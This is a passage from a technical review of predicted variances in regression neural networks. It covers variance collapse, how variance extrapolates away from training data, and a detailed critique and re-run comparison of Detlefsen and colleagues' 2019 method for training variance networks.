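But variances that are far too small can still be in the right order. Jordahn and colleagues removed the test molecules with the highest predicted variances step by step and measured the error on the rest. For most methods and properties the error fell, so the molecules with higher predicted variances tended to have larger errors. The order may survive because collapse shrinks all the variances by roughly the same factor, which preserves the ratios that the network learned before. If so, multiplying all the variances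 by a single factor can correct most of the shrinkage.

The order of the predicted variances was not always informative. Jordahn and colleagues report that on the four related energies, only their method gave properly calibrated variances that differed usefully between molecules, while rescaled plain NLL training barely beat a constant variance. Across all 13 tasks, the rescaled NLL model's nominal 80% intervals contained 89% of targets and its 99% intervals contained 98%, so its intervals still had the wrong shape after rescaling.

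Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon. When the variance starts to collapse, the NLL on validation data rises even if the mean is still improving. Anyone who stops at the lowest validation NLL will therefore keep an undertrained mean, and may blame the loss for its poor fit. Jordahn and colleagues recommend training until the mean has converged, then rescaling the variance.

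This could explain some of the poor results on tabular data, but not the poor fit to the sine wave in the previous section, part of which stayed unfitted even after very long training. Rescaling the variance would not have fixed that, because it doesn't change the mean. Both accounts are probably right about different data. On QM9, the mean fitted closely and the variance became too small, whereas the variance on the sine wave became too large because the mean fitted badly.

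Jordahn and colleagues left a direct test of their explanation to later work. The test would be to train the same networks twice on the data sets where earlier studies reported failures, stopping one run based on the error of the predicted mean and the other based on the NLL.

### Held-out data come from the same distribution

To test the variances on unfamiliar inputs, Jordahn and colleagues used 10,000 molecules from another dataset, Alchemy. They measured how often a random Alchemy molecule received a higher predicted variance than a random QM9 molecule. Guessing would give 50%. The average over the ten properties was 79% for the mixture, 82% for both plain NLL and β-NLL, and 85% for the single head. Results varied greatly by property. The mixture did better than plain NLL on the gap between two orbital energies (89% against 70%) but worse on U₀ (71% against 91%).

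Fitting the variance afterwards thus gave no consistent advantage on unfamiliar molecules. Molecular size may explain some of the separation with every method, because the networks add a positive contribution to the variance for each atom, and Alchemy includes larger molecules than QM9. The test also measures only how the variances rank, so a variance can rise on Alchemy and still be far too small for the errors there.

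Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) measured that second problem in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They trained networks to predict a number from an image, adjusted the 90% intervals until exactly 90% of the validation targets fell inside, and then checked how many test targets did. One task was to count the cells in a synthetic microscope image. When the test images came from the same distribution, the intervals from all five standard methods, including a variance network and an ensemble of five, contained very nearly 90% of the targets.

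Gustafsson and colleagues then restricted the training and validation images to between 50 and 150 cells, while the test images had between 1 and 200. The ensemble's intervals now contained only about 59% of the targets. If the test counts were evenly spread and coverage inside the training range stayed at 90%, the intervals contained about 27% of the targets outside it. Coverage fell steadily as they widened the difference between training and test images. On six real data sets where the test data differed from the training data, for example by coming from another hospital or country, none of the five methods reached 90% coverage. The best cases were between 82% and 89%, and on one set of tissue images most methods were between 55% and 70%.

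The adjustment had worked as intended on the validation data, but those data contained no image with fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells. A scaling factor has the same limit, because it multiplies the variance by the same number everywhere, including at inputs where there are no held-out residuals to check whether the variance was too small.

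## What determines the predicted variance where there are no training data?

Away from the training data, the predicted variance depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and how training proceeded. The NLL does not constrain the variance there, so it may rise, level off or fall towards zero as the input moves away from the data. Even if the network extrapolated the noise perfectly, its error bars would be too narrow, because the predicted mean is usually wrong there.

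### The loss outside the data support

The training loss is an average over the training points, and each term contains the predicted mean and variance at one training input. Two variance functions that agree at those inputs therefore have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

Unlimited data would remove this freedom inside the data support but not outside it. The expected loss is

∫ p(x) · E[NLL at x] dx

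where p(x) is the density of the inputs. Outside the support p(x) is zero, so the variance there contributes nothing to the integral.

On the toy data from the first section, the true noise variance is 0.09·(1 + x²), and the inputs run from 0 to 10. One network could continue this formula and predict a variance of 20.3 at x = 15. Another could stay at 9.1, the value at x = 10, and a third could drop to 0.000001. If the three agree between 0 and 10, they have the same loss on every training, validation or test set from that interval. The same is true for the CRPS, β-NLL and a variance fitted on held-out data, because these also use losses averaged over observed points.

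Detlefsen and colleagues analyse the same situation using a local likelihood, which weights each training point by its closeness to the input of interest. Far from all the data, every weight is close to zero, so the local log-likelihood is about zero whatever the target is. They interpret this as high entropy and conclude that the variance should be large there. A large variance is a sensible requirement, but it does not follow from the likelihood, which is just as flat when the variance is small.

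*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) describes a separate variance model for a network whose weights are already fixed, and states that this model can learn both the noise and an epistemic part of the variance. The result requires training the variance model on data from outside the original distribution, and it holds only in the regions those data cover.

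### Initial weights that training leaves unchanged

Some of the network's behaviour outside the data can come directly from its random starting weights. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs max(0, wx + b). Suppose its raw output is the log variance:

z(x) = c + Σ v·max(0, wx + b)

where the sum runs over the hidden units, each with its own v, w and b. A unit with w = 1 and b = −12 outputs zero at every input below 12, and therefore on all the toy data. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is proportional to the unit's output, so it is zero. The derivatives with respect to w and b are also zero, because the unit's output is flat there. Gradient descent leaves all three weights at their initial values.

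At x = 22 this unit outputs 10. If v is −0.5, the unit lowers the log variance by 5, which divides the variance by 148, and if v is +0.5, it multiplies the variance by 148. The training data don't favor either value. A penalty on the weights would pull v towards zero without changing its sign.

Something similar can happen with images. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it receive no gradient from the loss. When that pixel is bright in a new image, those random weights affect the network's output. Most other weights do change during training, but many combinations of them fit the same data. The order of the training examples, the learning rate and the stopping time affect which combination the network learns.

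### ReLU networks become straight lines

A ReLU network of any depth behaves in a simple way far from the data. Along a straight line x₀ + t·d, where d is a fixed direction and t is the distance travelled, the input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of t, so it crosses zero at most once. Beyond the last of these crossings, every first-layer unit outputs either zero or a linear function of t.

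The input to each second-layer unit is a weighted sum of those outputs, so from that point on it is also a straight line and crosses zero at most once more. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that, beyond some distance, the raw output is exactly

z(t) = at + b

The slope a and the constant b depend on the weights and the direction. The table shows the resulting variance for b = 0.

| Slope a | Output function | Variance at t = 10 | Variance at t = 20 | Far away |
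|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Exponential | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | Falls to zero |
| −0.5 | Softplus | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | Falls to zero |
| +0.5 | Exponential | 148 | 22,000 | Grows exponentially |
| +0.5 | Softplus | 5.0 | 10.0 | Grows in proportion to t |

If the slope is negative, the predicted variance keeps shrinking with both output functions as the input moves away from the data. If the error in the predicted mean grows by only 0.2 per unit of distance, it reaches 2 at t = 10, which is 24 predicted standard deviations.

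A positive slope is safer, but it doesn't guarantee the right variance. The mean of a ReLU network also becomes a straight line, so if the true curve stays bounded, the error of the mean usually grows in proportion to t. Under softplus, the predicted standard deviation grows only in proportion to √t. With a = 0.5 and a mean that is off by 1 per unit of distance, the error at t = 100 is 100 and the predicted standard deviation is 7.1. Under the exponential, the predicted standard deviation grows faster than any such error, but the intervals soon become too wide to be useful.

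The variance predicted by a well-fitted network can grow with distance from the data on one side and shrink on the other. On the toy data, the true log variance has a slope of about 0.20 at x = 10. A network that continues this slope predicts a variance of 24 at x = 15, not far from the true 20.3. Suppose that the same network's last straight piece on the left matches the true log variance at x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope is 0.69, so the predicted variance halves with each unit to the left of zero. At x = −5 the network predicts 0.0028, which is 830 times smaller than the true 2.34.

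### Activations that level off

A tanh unit approaches −1 or +1 as its input grows in magnitude, so the raw output of a tanh network levels off along a straight line. The variance then approaches a positive, finite value that still depends on the weights. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, the log variance approaches c + S as the input increases and c − S as it decreases, where c is the output constant and S is the sum of the output weights, each multiplied by the sign of its unit's input weight. So if the variance approaches ten times exp(c) on the right, it approaches a tenth of exp(c) on the left.

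In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) applied the variational method of Stirn and Knowles to simulated data whose noise was strongest in the middle. They set the prior to the highest noise level in the data, but the predicted uncertainty outside the data still levelled off at an arbitrary constant, because the prior entered the loss only at the training inputs.

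### Smoothness does not raise the variance

Jordahn and colleagues point out that smoothness doesn't force a regression network with a separate variance to become uncertain between two groups of training points. The mean can pass smoothly from one group to the next while the variance stays small all the way. A smooth classifier, by contrast, must be uncertain near the boundary between two classes. Suppose its raw score is zero at the boundary and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. Half a unit from the boundary, the score is between -1 and 1, so the classifier can't assign either class a probability above 73%.

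They also note a restriction on variance heads that are linear in the features of one layer. The variance from such a head depends on a single weighted sum of the features and always rises with that sum. If it rises when the features move in one direction, it falls when they move in the opposite direction, so it cannot rise in every direction away from the training features. Earlier layers could produce features that grow on all sides of the data, but this lowers the NLL only if it helps to fit the training targets.

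### The error of the mean

Suppose the network did extrapolate the noise perfectly. The expected squared error of a prediction at x would be

σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

where σ²(x) is the true noise variance, f is the true curve and μ is the predicted mean. A perfect noise estimate contains only the first term. Where there are data, the residuals include the error of the mean, so training can add it to the variance. Where there are none, no residual shows how large that error is.

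Two examples with the toy data illustrate the size of the omission. In the first, the data between x = 4 and x = 6 are missing, and the mean crosses the gap in a straight line between the correct values at its ends. The second uses all the original data and looks at x = 15, where the mean either stays at its correct value for x = 10 or continues from x = 10 at the slope it has there. The last column shows how many targets fall within a nominal 95% interval based on the exact noise variance.

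| Input and mean | Noise variance | Squared error of the mean | Targets inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5, straight line across the gap | 2.3 | 6.0 | 64% |
| x = 15, mean held constant | 20.3 | 231 | 8% |
| x = 15, mean continues its slope | 20.3 | 3,584 | Almost none |

The noise variance is the same in the last two rows, but the squared error of the mean differs by a factor of more than 15, so no noise estimate could distinguish the two cases. More data from the original interval would not help either. The mean would become more accurate there, so the learned variance would approach the noise variance alone, but the mean at x = 15 could remain just as wrong.

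Suppose an engineer knows that an instrument has the same noise everywhere. The engineer would then know the noise level outside the training data too, but this would give no information about the height of the curve where it hasn't been measured.

### The variance bounds in PETS

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* while building PETS, a planner that chooses a robot's actions by simulating their outcomes with learned dynamics models. During learning, the planner often needs predictions for states that are not in the training data. They report that the predicted variance for these states was arbitrary and occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity, but they do not say how often this happened.

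The straight-line argument would explain both outcomes. PETS exponentiates the raw output, and its hidden units use the swish function, u/(1 + exp(−u)). Swish approaches zero when u is very negative and approaches u when u is very positive, so such a network behaves much like a ReLU network far from the data.

To prevent these extremes, they bounded the log variance z between a lower value m and an upper value M, in two steps:

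z′ = M − softplus(M − z)

log σ² = m + softplus(z′ − m)

The first step leaves z almost unchanged if it is well below M and brings it close to M if it is far above. The second step does the same at the lower end, with m as the bound. Training adjusts M and m along with the weights, and a small penalty keeps them close to the range of variances predicted on the training data. If that range is 0.01 to 1, raw log variances of −20 and +20 give variances of 0.010 and 1.01, instead of the 0.000000002 and 485 million they would give without the bounds.

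Chua and colleagues say that the bounds helped significantly, which is plausible, since a single infinite or near-zero variance can ruin a simulation. But bounding the variance doesn't make it more informative about unfamiliar inputs, because the arbitrary slope of the raw output still determines whether it ends up near the upper or the lower bound. The upper bound can also be much too low. On the toy data it would be about 9.1, the largest noise variance in the interval. At x = 15, the expected squared error is 251 even if the mean stays constant, about 28 times that bound. PETS represents uncertainty about the dynamics by the disagreement among several networks, not by this variance.

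### The same molecules with different variances

In theory, the predicted variance can rise or fall outside the training data, so we need measurements to see how it behaves in practice. The Alchemy test by Jordahn and colleagues is useful because it compares the same familiar molecules (QM9) and unfamiliar molecules (Alchemy) for every property. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a random Alchemy molecule had a higher predicted variance than a random QM9 molecule (guessing gives 50%), averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

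| Property | Plain NLL | β-NLL | Faithful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy (U) | 91.9 ± 0.5 | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 70.1 ± 2.1 |
| Polarisability | 83.5 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 3.3 |
| Zero-point energy | 76.0 ± 1.7 | 80.9 ± 1.6 | 55.6 ± 3.1 |
| Gap between orbital energies | 69.8 ± 8.2 | 67.9 ± 13.7 | 65.4 ± 6.5 |
| HOMO energy | 68.0 ± 6.1 | 70.8 ± 10.1 | 39.9 ± 13.6 |

The predicted variance usually rose on the unfamiliar molecules, even though the loss does not constrain it there. But the rise depended strongly on which property the network predicted. With a threshold that classified 95% of one set of molecules correctly, plain NLL misclassified 37% of the other set for the internal energy and 94% for the orbital gap. The distance between the two sets was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain this difference.

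The starting weights also mattered, at least for some properties. For β-NLL on the orbital gap, the standard error of 13.7 implies a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between runs that used the same data and method. For faithful training on the HOMO energy, the average of 39.9% is within sampling error of guessing, but at least one of the three runs must have given the unfamiliar molecules lower variances more often than higher ones.

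The features available to the variance head also made a difference. When Jordahn and colleagues fitted separate variance heads to the layers of a frozen network that predicts U, the head on the second of the five layers reached 79%, while those on the last two reached 57% and 62%. All the heads had the same mean and the same held-out data. The choice of layer may also explain the low figures for faithful training, which predicts the variance from the last layer only.

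The larger size of some Alchemy molecules may contribute to the rise. Jordahn and colleagues found that neither the error nor the predicted variance simply increased with the number of atoms. This makes size less likely to be the whole explanation, but comparing QM9 and Alchemy molecules with equal numbers of atoms would be a more direct test.

### Images that pull the prediction towards the average

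In early experiments on images, the variance did not seem to respond to unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal found that the aleatoric variance, averaged over all pixels of the test images, stayed roughly constant on an unrelated data set, while the epistemic uncertainty rose. The object detectors discussed earlier are one exception, because their entropy did rise on unfamiliar images.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the Gaussian NLL on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The predicted variance rose as they rotated images of the digit 6 further or added more noise to pictures of cars.

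They explain this as a return to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction a network can make if it ignores its input. For the Gaussian NLL, this is the mean and variance of all the training targets. That variance is usually much larger than the noise at any one input, because it also includes the variation in the average target from one input to another.

The raw output of a network is a weighted sum of its last features plus a constant. Kang and colleagues propose that the features shrink on unfamiliar inputs, which leaves the constants to determine the output. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, the features in the later layers shrank as the images became less familiar, and the constants were close to the optimal constant solution. But they showed this match for networks trained with cross-entropy and squared error, and their theory covers only a simplified form of classification,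 so the explanation is less well supported for the variance of a Gaussian.

This result is compatible with the linear extrapolation of ReLU networks because the two results describe different changes to the input. Moving far along a straight line makes the input values larger, and the features usually grow with them. Blurring or rotating an image keeps the pixel values in their normal range but removes the patterns that the features respond to.

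Some corruptions enlarge the features instead of shrinking them. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict age from the face photographs in UTKFace. Blurring the photographs shrank the features and moved the predictions towards the constant solution. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, enlarged the features and moved the predictions further from the constant solution. The networks also predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because they had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The measure of distance combines the mean and the variance, so it does not show how the variance alone changed, but it does show that a network can move away from the cautious constant prediction as its inputs become less familiar.

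Even if the network returned completely to the constant solution, its predicted variance would rise only to that of the training targets. This is adequate if the new targets have a similar spread. In the cell-counting test by Gustafsson and colleagues, the training images contained between 50 and 150 cells. If those counts were evenly spread, the constant solution would predict 100 cells with a standard deviation of 29, and a test image with 200 cells would lie 3.5 standard deviations from the prediction.

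In practice the return may also be only partial. Kang and colleagues observed it on regression sets that include skin-lesion images from the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, where the training and test patients come from different countries. In the benchmark, the adjusted 90% intervals of all five standard methods contained too few test targets on this set and on the other real data. Each group trained its own networks, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that predictions can move towards the constant solution while the intervals remain too narrow.

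## What did Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg find, and does their repair work?

In 2019 Detlefsen and colleagues fitted a variance network to toy data and found that its variance was too small where there were data and did not rise where there were none. They proposed four changes and reported much better likelihoods with all four combined. When Stirn and Knowles reran the code, the gains disappeared and the error bars were too wide. The change meant for extrapolation does raise the variance away from the data, but only towards a value that the user picks, and the main benchmark did not test it.

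### The toy fit and an error in its code

Detlefsen and colleagues compared their combined network with five other models on 500 toy points. Two were a plain variance network and an ensemble of five such networks. The third was a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown curve as random and becomes less certain away from the data. The last two were a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the predictions vary. They concluded from plots of the predicted standard deviations that only the combined network followed the growing noise without underestimating it and also predicted a high variance outside the data.

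Stirn and Knowles later found that the code for this experiment left out the factor of ½ in the log-variance term of the Gaussian likelihood. With log s in place of ½ log s, where s is the predicted variance, the loss at a point with residual r is lowest at s = r²/2 instead of r², so the predicted standard deviation comes out 29% too small. Correcting the mistake made the combined method's variance much more accurate between 0 and 10. If the plain network used the same faulty formula, the mistake also explains part of the underestimation that motivated the paper.

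Stirn and Knowles also fitted a version of their model without a variance penalty, and it was as accurate on that interval as the corrected 2019 method. Likelihood training can therefore learn the noise in the toy data without the four changes.

### Mini-batches of neighbours

Most networks learn from mini-batches, small random samples of the training data. Detlefsen and colleagues argue that a point without neighbours in its batch can teach the network about the mean there but not about the variance, because one observation can't reveal how far others would scatter. They therefore sample neighbours together:

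1. Before training, they find the k nearest neighbours of each of the N training points, counting the point itself.
2. For each batch, they draw m points at random.
3. For each of these, they draw n of its k neighbours.

Points in crowded regions are neighbours of many others, so this procedure draws them more often. To correct for that, Detlefsen and colleagues divide each point's loss by its inclusion probability, a method from survey sampling named after Horvitz and Thompson. The probability for point j is

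π_j = (m/N) · (n/k) · c_j

where c_j is the number of training points that have j among their k nearest neighbours. Suppose that N = 1,000, m = 1, n = 10 and k = 20. A point with c_j = 20 has a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 100. An isolated point that is a neighbour only of itself has a probability of 0.0005 and a weight of 2,000. It appears a twentieth as often but counts twenty times as much.

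A reviewer of the paper by Detlefsen and colleagues objected that this reweighting gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary total loss, so training should reach the same result as with ordinary mini-batches. The objection is sound, because a data point's contribution to the variance gradient depends on its own residual and predicted variance, not on the other points in the batch.

Detlefsen and colleagues reply in *NeurIPS Rebuttal for “Reliable training and estimation of variance networks”* (2019) that the improvement more likely comes from avoiding local minima. Their measurements fit this explanation. With neighbour batches, the variance network's gradients varied less from batch to batch and affected fewer weights, while the mean network's gradients hardly changed.

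### Updating the mean and the variance in turn

The second change is to update the mean and the variance separately. As Stirn and Knowles describe the code, the first half of training fits only the mean, with a fixed variance. The second half alternates between training the mean network and the variance network, switching every few batches. While the mean is fixed, a single squared residual is a usable but noisy estimate of the variance at that point.

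But the fixed mean may still be wrong. If it passes through a training target, the residual there is zero and the variance still collapses. Nix and Weigend avoided this in their second phase by fitting the variance to held-out residuals, whereas Detlefsen and colleagues use the same training data for both networks. They concede in the rebuttal that their methods do not solve overfitting, and that the variance is more likely to overfit when the mean fits the data perfectly.

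### A distribution over the variance

The third change replaces the single predicted variance with an inverse-gamma distribution over possible variances. Two networks output its parameters, α and β. Averaging the Gaussian density over this distribution gives

p(y | x) = [β^α / (Γ(α)√(2π))] · Γ(α + ½) / (β + r²/2)^(α + ½)

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a Student-t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom. Its variance is β/(α − 1) if α is above 1. For large α it is almost Gaussian, and for small α it has much heavier tails.

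Heavy tails greatly reduce the loss from a large error. With α = 2 and β = 1, the variance is 1 and a residual of 10 gives a loss of 9.5, leaving out the constant, compared with 50 for a Gaussian of the same variance. A network can then keep narrow error bars on most points without a heavy penalty for the few large errors, which it cannot do with the Gaussian likelihood of the third section.

It can also neglect the large errors. When Stirn and Knowles trained a network with only this change on the Yacht data, its RMSE was 15.0, compared with 3.4 for the plain network, yet its log-likelihood was almost as high (−1.73 against −1.55). On Fashion-MNIST, a generative model with a Student-t output had by far the highest likelihood of the models they tried, but its average images and samples were unrecognisable.

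The Student-t likelihood does not prevent collapse either. At a residual of zero, the density is proportional to 1/√β, so it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Segonne and colleagues split the variance into two factors, β/α and α/(α − 1), and interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The second factor falls from 2 at α = 2 to about 1.05 at α = 20. But the network outputs α, and the likelihood constrains it only at the training inputs, so this factor need not grow where data are missing.

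### A variance that returns to a preset value

The fourth change is the only one aimed at inputs outside the data. Detlefsen and colleagues place up to 500 reference points among the training inputs, using the k-means clustering method, and let training move them. For a new input x, δ is the distance to the nearest reference point. The final variance is a blend of the network's own variance and a preset value η:

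σ̂²(x) = (1 − ν) · σ²(x) + ν · η

ν = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − δ/γ))

The weight ν rises from 0.001 at a reference point towards 1 far from it, and γ controls how quickly. The table gives the result for γ = 1, a network variance of 0.1 and η = 4.

| Distance to nearest reference point | Weight on η | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 3.83 |

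Far from the data, the variance now approaches η in every direction, as long as the network's output stays bounded. Detlefsen and colleagues modelled this on Gaussian processes with a stationary covariance, whose variance also returns to a fixed level away from the data.

The user has to choose η without data from the region where it matters. A natural choice is the variance of all the training targets, which is about 17 for the toy data. That is far below the expected squared error of 251 at x = 15 in the previous section, where the mean stayed constant. A very large η can make the predicted variance too high near the training data, because ν never falls below 0.001 and so the variance can't fall below η/1,000. With η = 1,000, the variance would be at least 1 everywhere, even if the true noise variance were 0.1.

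The value of γ is also a problem. It starts at 1.5, and training is set up to reduce it. When there are fewer than 500 training points, Detlefsen and colleagues use as many reference points as training points. Each training point then starts at distance zero from a reference point, where ν is 0.001 for every γ, so the training likelihood initially does not depend on γ. But ν does depend on γ at new inputs between the training points. At a distance of 1, it is 0.002 for γ = 1.5 and 0.96 for γ = 0.1.

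### Thirteen data sets

The main experiment used 13 regression data sets from the public UCI repository. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 on the two largest sets. The table shows test log-likelihoods for nine sets (higher is better). The last column was calculated separately and is not from the paper. It shows the score of a Gaussian with one constant variance and the combined network's RMSE, which is −(1.42 + log RMSE).

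| Data set | RMSE, combined | Plain network | Ensemble | Combined | Constant variance (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.11 | −3.64 | −2.45 | −2.09 | −2.55 |
| Concrete | 5.75 | −4.23 | −3.06 | −1.78 | −3.17 |
| Energy | 1.70 | −3.78 | −1.48 | −1.68 | −1.95 |
| Power plant | 4.12 | −4.26 | −2.77 | −1.19 | −2.83 |
| Protein | 4.52 | −2.95 | −2.80 | −2.83 | −2.93 |
| Red wine | 0.68 | −1.19 | −0.93 | 1.21 | −1.03 |
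| White wine | 0.72 | −1.29 | −0.99 | 0.40 | −1.09 |
| Yacht | 1.27 | −4.12 | −1.18 | −0.07 | −1.66 |
| Year | 8.85 | −5.21 | −3.42 | −3.01 | −3.60 |

Detlefsen and colleagues count the combined network as best on ten of the 13, including Protein, although the ensemble scored slightly higher there and they rank it first in their text. They also write that the plain network was worst in every case, but the Bayesian network was worse on white wine, at −1.41.

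They attribute the gain to the variance, arguing that all the networks had nearly the same RMSE. This is only roughly true. The plain network's RMSE was 7.71 on Concrete, compared with 5.75 for the combined network, and 12.47 on Year, compared with 8.85. Still, the better mean on Concrete accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.45 difference in log-likelihood, so most of the reported gain there came from the predicted distribution.

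The test points were a random sample of the same data as the training points, so they lie within the data support or very close to it. Their likelihoods therefore provide almost no evidence about extrapolation.

### Likelihoods that are hard to reconcile with the errors

On Power plant, the dropout, Bayesian and ensemble models had almost the same RMSE as the combined network. Their log-likelihoods were between −2.89 and −2.77, close to the −2.83 that a constant variance would give. The combined network's log-likelihood was −1.19, which is 1.64 higher than the constant-variance value, so the density it gave the targets was about five times as high on a geometric average.

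A variance that changes with the input can improve the likelihood, but an improvement this large would be extraordinary. For a Gaussian network with correct variances to reach a log-likelihood of −1.19, the geometric mean of its standard deviations would have to be about 0.8. Since the RMSE was 4.12, most predictions would have to be very accurate and a minority extremely poor, and the network would have to be able to tell which were which. The plain likelihood networks learned nothing like this from the same data.

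The sparse Gaussian process, an approximation for larger data sets, has a similar discrepancy. Its RMSE on Power plant was 4.65, which corresponds to a log-likelihood of −2.96 with a constant variance, but the reported value was −1.90. Gaussian process regression with standard settings assumes constant noise, so a gain of this size is also surprising. This could be because the likelihoods of different models were not on the same scale.

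### Weather, ablation and active learning

Detlefsen and colleagues tested the predicted variance directly on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures. For each calendar day, they treated the variance across years as the true value and measured the average absolute error of the predicted variance. The combined network had the lowest error, closely followed by the ensemble and the Gaussian process. The plain network, the Bayesian network and dropout severely underestimated the variance.

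This is better evidence about the variance than a likelihood, although 130 observations leave the "true" variance for one day uncertain by about 12%. It also concerns days with plenty of data. If the plain network trained on all the years, it had far too many observations per day to fit the noise, so its low variance would suggest poor optimisation, which is consistent with the rebuttal's explanation of the sampler.

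An ablation study tested the changes separately and together. The sampler and the inverse-gamma distribution improved the likelihood most on four UCI data sets, and none of the changes made it worse than the baseline. The extrapolation change had little effect, as one would expect when the test points lie within the data support.

The active-learning experiment began with 20% of each data set for training and another 60% as a pool. In each of ten rounds, the model added the pool points with the highest predicted variance to its training set. The combined network learned faster on Boston, Superconduct and Power plant, and matched the best models on the others. But high predicted variance can come from noise in the data or from what the model has not yet learned. On the toy data, an accurate variance network would keep selecting points near x = 10, where the noise is greatest, even after it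 had learned the mean there.

### Decoders with a meaningful variance

Detlefsen and colleagues also applied the four changes to the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses data into codes and reconstructs the data from them. Their first test, which is the paper's clearest demonstration of extrapolation, used artificial data with two-dimensional codes in the shape of two half-moons. The decoder's variance was low near the codes of the training data both in the standard VAE and with the four changes. Away from those codes, it was arbitrary in the standard VAE but high with the changes.

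Hauberg had already addressed the decoder problem with Arvanitidis and Hansen in *Latent Space Oddity* (2018). Away from the data, their architecture also drives the variance to a specified value, but they fit the variance after the rest of the model, while Detlefsen and colleagues fit it during training.

The combined method raised the average test log-likelihood on all four image data sets. The last column shows the gain divided by the number of values in each image.

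| Images | Standard VAE | Combined VAE | Gain per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,915 | 2,018 | 0.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,481 | 1,567 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,809 | 1,891 | 0.03 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,606 | 3,614 | 0.003 |

The gain on SVHN is about the size of its standard error over three training runs. These likelihoods again come from test images of the same kind as the training images, so they do not measure the variance on unfamiliar codes.

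### What happened when others ran the method

Stirn and Knowles ran the 2019 code on ten UCI datasets, with 20 random splits of each. They added early stopping on the validation likelihood, as they did for their own models. The table gives the log-likelihoods for the seven single-target datasets that both papers used.

| Data set | Combined, reported in 2019 | Combined, re-run | Plain network, re-run | Student-t only, re-run |
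|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.09 | −2.98 | −2.42 | −2.37 |
| Concrete | −1.78 | −3.66 | −3.06 | −3.10 |
| Power plant | −1.19 | −3.26 | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Superconduct | −2.43 | −5.21 | −3.51 | −3.41 |
| Red wine | 1.21 | −1.04 | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| White wine | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| Yacht | −0.07 | −3.15 | −1.55 | −1.73 |

The plain network had a higher average likelihood than the combined method on all ten sets. It also did much better than the 2019 plain network, which scored −4.26 on Power plant and −4.12 on Yacht. The data splits and training settings differ, but a good part of the original gap probably came from a poorly trained baseline.

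In the re-run, the combined method's error bars were too wide, the opposite of the fault it was meant to repair. On the Power plant dataset, its average predicted variance exceeded the average squared error by 69. The squared error was about 19, so the variance was about 4.7 times too large. A constant Gaussian variance of that size would give a log-likelihood of −3.26, the same as in the re-run, which suggests that the predicted variance hardly changed with the input.

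Early stopping may be partly responsible. The variance network begins to learn only in the second half of training, after 50,000 batches on the larger datasets. Stirn and Knowles stopped after 50 passes through the data without improvement, or about 1,700 batches on Power plant. If this rule was already active in the first half, it could have ended training before the variance network was updated at all. The re-run is therefore strong evidence that the reported numbers are hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence about how well the method can work when tuned well. The combined method's mean predictions had the lowest RMSE of all the models on Yacht (2.4), but the highest on Boston, Concrete and Energy.

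The extrapolation was also less reliable when Stirn and Knowles re-ran the toy experiment. Even after they corrected the 2019 method's code, it did not consistently predict more than the true variance outside the training interval. They used slightly different noise, whose variance reaches 20 at the end of their test range, x = 14, so the result there depends on the choice of η.

The VAE re-run failed more clearly. On Fashion-MNIST, the combined method had a log-likelihood of −1,624, compared with 2,154 for a standard VAE. Stirn and Knowles explain that training had put the full weight on the preset variance, which was 10 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This explanation fits the score, since a variance of 10 at each of the 784 pixels gives a log-likelihood of −1,624. A γ close to zero would put nearly all the weight on the preset variance, because ν is then almost 1 at any code that does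 not coincide with a reference point.

Segonne and colleagues, who again include Hauberg, obtained a better result for the 2019 method. They used 24 UCI sets, half of them altered to create a gap in the inputs. For each input feature, they sorted the data by that feature and moved the middle third to the test set. The 2019 method had the best average likelihood on four sets, a Bayesian network on 11, the method of Stirn and Knowles on five, and plain variance networks and deep ensembles on none. These counts support the 2019 method's advantage over a plain network, but they don't show how large it is or whether the four sets were among those with gaps.

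### The objections and the authors' replies

Two reviewers doubted that nearest neighbours would be meaningful in high dimensions, which matters because both the sampler and the extrapolation depend on straight-line distance. Suppose an input has 90 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance from a typical point to the centre of the data is then about 9.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Shifting one feature by three standard deviations raises the typical distance only to 9.9, so distance hardly separates a shifted input from a familiar one.

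Detlefsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their rebuttal but give three replies. First, variance is a squared distance, so it may be inherently hard to estimate in high dimensions. Second, nearest neighbours often work better in practice than theory suggests, and the method worked on MNIST, whose images have hundreds of pixels. Third, a learned measure of distance could replace the ordinary one.

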